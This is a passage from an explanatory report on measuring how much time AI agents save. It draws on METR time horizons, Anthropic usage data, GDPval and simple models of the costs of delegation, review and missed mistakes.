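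Researchers can estimate time savings from records of AI use instead of people's memories, but they still have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate this for 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, and the researcher regarded them as a soft upper limit on the true gain. People tend to give an agent the jobs that it does well.

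Random assignment is the best protection against this kind of choice, but only for the people who take part and the tasks they submit. It also measures AI's effect on individuals better than its effect on companies. If half of a company's developers get AI and all of them share the same reviewers, the extra code from that half can delay the other half's work. The trial would then overstate how much the company would gain by giving everyone AI.

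Researchers can use output counts, like those from He and colleagues, to track a whole company for years and see where work piles up. These counts are most useful when researchers count something close to what customers receive, such as releases, and check its quality. Counts of code are easier to collect but also easier to inflate.

Analysing the trend in a laboratory's models comes closest to measuring the progress that research is meant to produce. But METR studied only one company and had no similar company without AI to compare it with, so other changes at Anthropic after October 2025 could explain part of the doubling. The doubling is therefore good evidence that progress has sped up on the kinds of tasks the index covers, but much weaker evidence of how much AI contributed.

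## How does human help change the length of task AI can handle?

With some human help, an agent can be useful on tasks several times longer than its time horizon. The gain shrinks as the helper spends more time giving instructions, checking the results and redoing what went wrong.

### What a person adds

The agent in the earlier worked example has a one-hour horizon and completes about 23% of four-hour tasks. Suppose its user splits such a task into four one-hour parts. If the agent works through all four without checks, and its failures are independent, it gets every part right only one time in 16. Splitting the task therefore helps only if the user checks each part before the next one begins, so that a failure wastes one hour of work instead of four.

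Suppose she spends 40 minutes on instructions and checks whether she hands over the task whole or in four parts, and does by hand whatever the agent gets wrong. Handing it over whole takes about 225 minutes of her time on average, only slightly less than the 240 she would need without AI. Handing it over in parts takes an average of 160 minutes, because she has to do an average of two parts herself. Early checks probably help the most, since Zhao and colleagues found that failed runs tend to go wrong early.

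A person can also supply information that the agent lacks. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened versions and had particular trouble working out the missing context, which someone who knows the job might supply in a minute.

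### Conversations compared with single requests

The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index gives some idea of how much this help matters in ordinary use. Anthropic (2026) analysed a million conversations on its chat service, Claude.ai, and a million records from its API, all from one week in November 2025. Companies use the API to send requests to the model from their own software. In a conversation, the user can add details or object to an answer, whereas each API record contains one request and one reply.

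| | API | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | 49% | 67% |
| Average time a person would need alone | 1.7 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Average time for a person with AI | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Task length at 50% success | 3.5 hours | About 19 hours |

On the API, success fell from about 60% on tasks under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. On Claude.ai, it fell much more slowly. The 19-hour figure comes from extending a straight line through the Claude.ai data. Anthropic suggests that a conversation breaks a complex task into smaller steps and lets the user correct course after each one.

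Claude estimated the success of each task and the time a person would need. The researchers compared its judgements on Claude.ai with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations, and used internal and synthetic data to check the API measures. They are confident that the measures are directionally accurate, but not that they are exact. The 19-hour figure is especially sensitive to errors. If the line passes through the Claude.ai averages in the table, success falls by only about one percentage point per hour of task length. Overestimating success by five points would then move the 50% mark from 14 hours to 19.

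Users also chose which tasks to bring. Companies choose API tasks that suit automation, while chat users choose tasks that benefit from discussion, and people may avoid tasks they expect to fail. Some API records also come from the middle of a longer exchange, so a later request may have fixed a reply that counted as a failure. The fivefold difference between 3.5 and 19 hours therefore does not measure the effect of human help. Measuring that effect would require randomly assigning the same tasks to API and chat use.

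The 3.5 hours isn't the same as a METR horizon either, although METR's estimates for Anthropic's models of the time were similar. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.86, an agent with a 3.5-hour horizon would complete 84% of half-hour tasks, far more than the 60% success rate on the API for tasks under an hour.

### How often people step in

Anthropic also studied how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops or the user interrupts. The median was around 45 seconds, according to the newsletter Latent Space. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a forum copy of the findings, reports that the time among the longest-running sessions nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The time rose smoothly across model releases, which Anthropic took as a sign that the models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them.

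The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Running time therefore depends on who uses the agent and for what. It also can't be compared directly with a time horizon, which is measured in human working time.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that agents needed less help, although the staff and their tasks may also have changed. The count also doesn't measure how much help people gave, since an intervention could be a single word of approval or an hour of debugging.

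Experienced users let the agent act without approval more often than beginners, but they also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching for problems, which can still take a lot of time. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later Anthropic study.

Some people now divide their attention among several agents. In October 2026, OpenAI's researchers each ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day, Infobae reports, and two-thirds of them ran four or more agents at once at peak times. This makes it hard to say how many human minutes went into any one task.

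### When delegation saves time

A simple model shows when handing over a task is worth the effort:

expected human time = c + (1 − p) × H

- c is the time spent on instruction and review.
- p is the chance that the agent succeeds.
- H is the time the person would need to do the task by hand.

The model assumes that the person notices every failure and then does the whole task herself. Suppose a task would take her three hours, instructing the agent and reviewing its work take 30 minutes, and the agent succeeds 46% of the time, as OpenAI's agents did on tasks of two to four hours. Her expected time is 30 + 0.54 × 180, or about 127 minutes, which makes her 1.4 times as fast. Even an agent that never failed would make her only six times as fast, because she would still spend 30 minutes on instruction and review.

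Delegation breaks even when p = c/H, which is 17% here. An agent can therefore save time even on tasks it usually fails, as long as instruction and review are quick.

If instruction and review take a fixed share r of the time needed to do the task by hand, the longest task worth delegating is the one on which the agent's success rate is r. METR's formula gives that length as h × (1/r − 1)^(1/β), where h is the agent's time horizon and β is the slope. The table shows the results for an agent with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.86.

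| Instruction and review, as a share of doing the task by hand | Longest task worth delegating |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour |
| 27% | 3.2 hours |
| 17% | 6.5 hours |
| 10% | 13 hours |

The 50% horizon is the right cut-off only if explaining the task and checking the result takes the user half as long as doing the task. Task lengths here are how long the user would take, so an expert who works much faster than METR's baseliners would have a shorter cut-off. The bottom rows also depend on METR's curve being accurate at low success rates.

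The speed-up in the three-hour example depends heavily on the assumptions. If a failed attempt leaves enough usable work to halve the remaining job, her expected time falls to 79 minutes and the speed-up rises to 2.3. If instruction and review take 90 minutes instead of 30, her expected time is 187 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand.

The model leaves out the cost of running the agent. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent computation a day in October, so a company that paid those prices could save time and still lose money.

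### Mistakes that get through

Suppose the reviewer in the three-hour example misses one failure in five. She redoes fewer tasks, so her expected time falls from 127 minutes to 108, and she appears to work 1.7 times as fast as without AI. But about 11% of the finished tasks now contain a mistake that someone else will have to deal with later. If each mistake takes ten hours, the true average is 173 minutes per task, and almost all of the time saved by using AI is lost.

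*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes reporting a "break-even defect cost", the time saved per task divided by the extra mistakes per task. In this example, if she makes no mistakes when working alone, it is 72 minutes divided by 0.108, or about 670 minutes. Delegation therefore saves time overall only if a missed mistake wastes less than about 11 hours.

Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes on average and 84.5% got the right answer. With GPT-4 and an overview of prompting, they took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. Using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if fixing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes, which seems unlikely for advice that a client will act on.

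More careful review catches more mistakes but takes longer. In Lijo's model, the chance of missing a mistake falls exponentially with checking time, and the reviewer stops when further checking would take more time than it saves. A better AI therefore shortens the review, but about as many mistakes get through as before, until the AI is so reliable that checking isn't worthwhile. If finding a mistake takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten and missing it wastes ten hours, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls to about 0.85%. Showing with 95% confidence that an AI is this reliable would take 352 checked drafts in a row without a mistake.

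Too much trust in the AI makes review shorter and worse. Lijo tested this with an AI model reviewing financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer that the error rate was 3%, it made far fewer checks, and 22.5% of the finished briefs had a wrong figure. When it knew the true rate, none of the finished briefs had one. The reviewer was an AI model with explicit costs in its instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be for people.

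### Comparison with GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues used nearly the same model to estimate how much time AI could save on 220 of GDPval's tasks. In their model, an expert reviews the AI's draft and does the task from scratch if the draft isn't good enough. Experts estimated that the tasks take them 404 minutes on average, and graders took 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred it to the human expert's work 39% of the time.

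The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, a speed-up of 1.12. The speed-up is smaller than in the three-hour example because review takes 27% of the task's time and the success rate is lower. The expert breaks even at a success rate of about 28%, which explains why GPT-4o slows the expert down while o4-mini roughly breaks even.

| Model | Drafts preferred to the expert's | Speed-up with one try | Speed-up with repeated tries |
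|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

Without counting review or corrections, GPT-5 would look 90 times faster than the expert. The last column assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success. This is too optimistic if the model always fails some tasks, as METR found for GPT-5 on software tasks. But the expert's feedback could improve later attempts and make them faster to review.

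The 1.12 speed-up is calculated as if every draft that graders didn't prefer were useless, which probably makes it too low. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 drafts that had lost to a human's, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only those drafts had to be redone, they would make up at most 18% of all tasks, and the speed-up would be about 2.2. Lijo calculates that the speed-up would be limited to about 3.6 even if every draft were usable, because each one would still need review.

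In other respects the estimate is too favourable to AI. It leaves out the time spent writing instructions, and 44 minutes of writing would cancel the time saved by trying GPT-5 once. It also assumes that review catches every unusable draft. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3% of GPT-5's losses.

### What an assisted time horizon would have to report

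An assisted time horizon would be the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time with a stated amount of human help. Without a limit on that help, the figure would mean little, since a skilled person with enough time could do the whole task. Researchers would have to count the minutes people spend on instructions, review and corrections, and test several limits on that time. They would also need to measure how far the helper gets alone in the same time.

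The helper's skill matters as much as the time they spend. A maintainer who knows the code might find in one minute a problem that would take a contractor ten. Familiarity with AI may help too. In the March edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that more experienced users attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to get successful responses. They may have learned to use the model better, or people who got poor results may have stopped using it. Researchers who report an assisted horizon should therefore state how well the helpers know both the work and the AI, and use similar helpers for each model they compare.

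Someone who doesn't know how much help the agent received also needs to check the final work. Otherwise, a reviewer who accepts faulty work would make the horizon look longer. A complete report might list a horizon of eight hours at 50% success, with 20 minutes of help from an engineer new to the project and hidden mistakes in 3% of the work she accepted.
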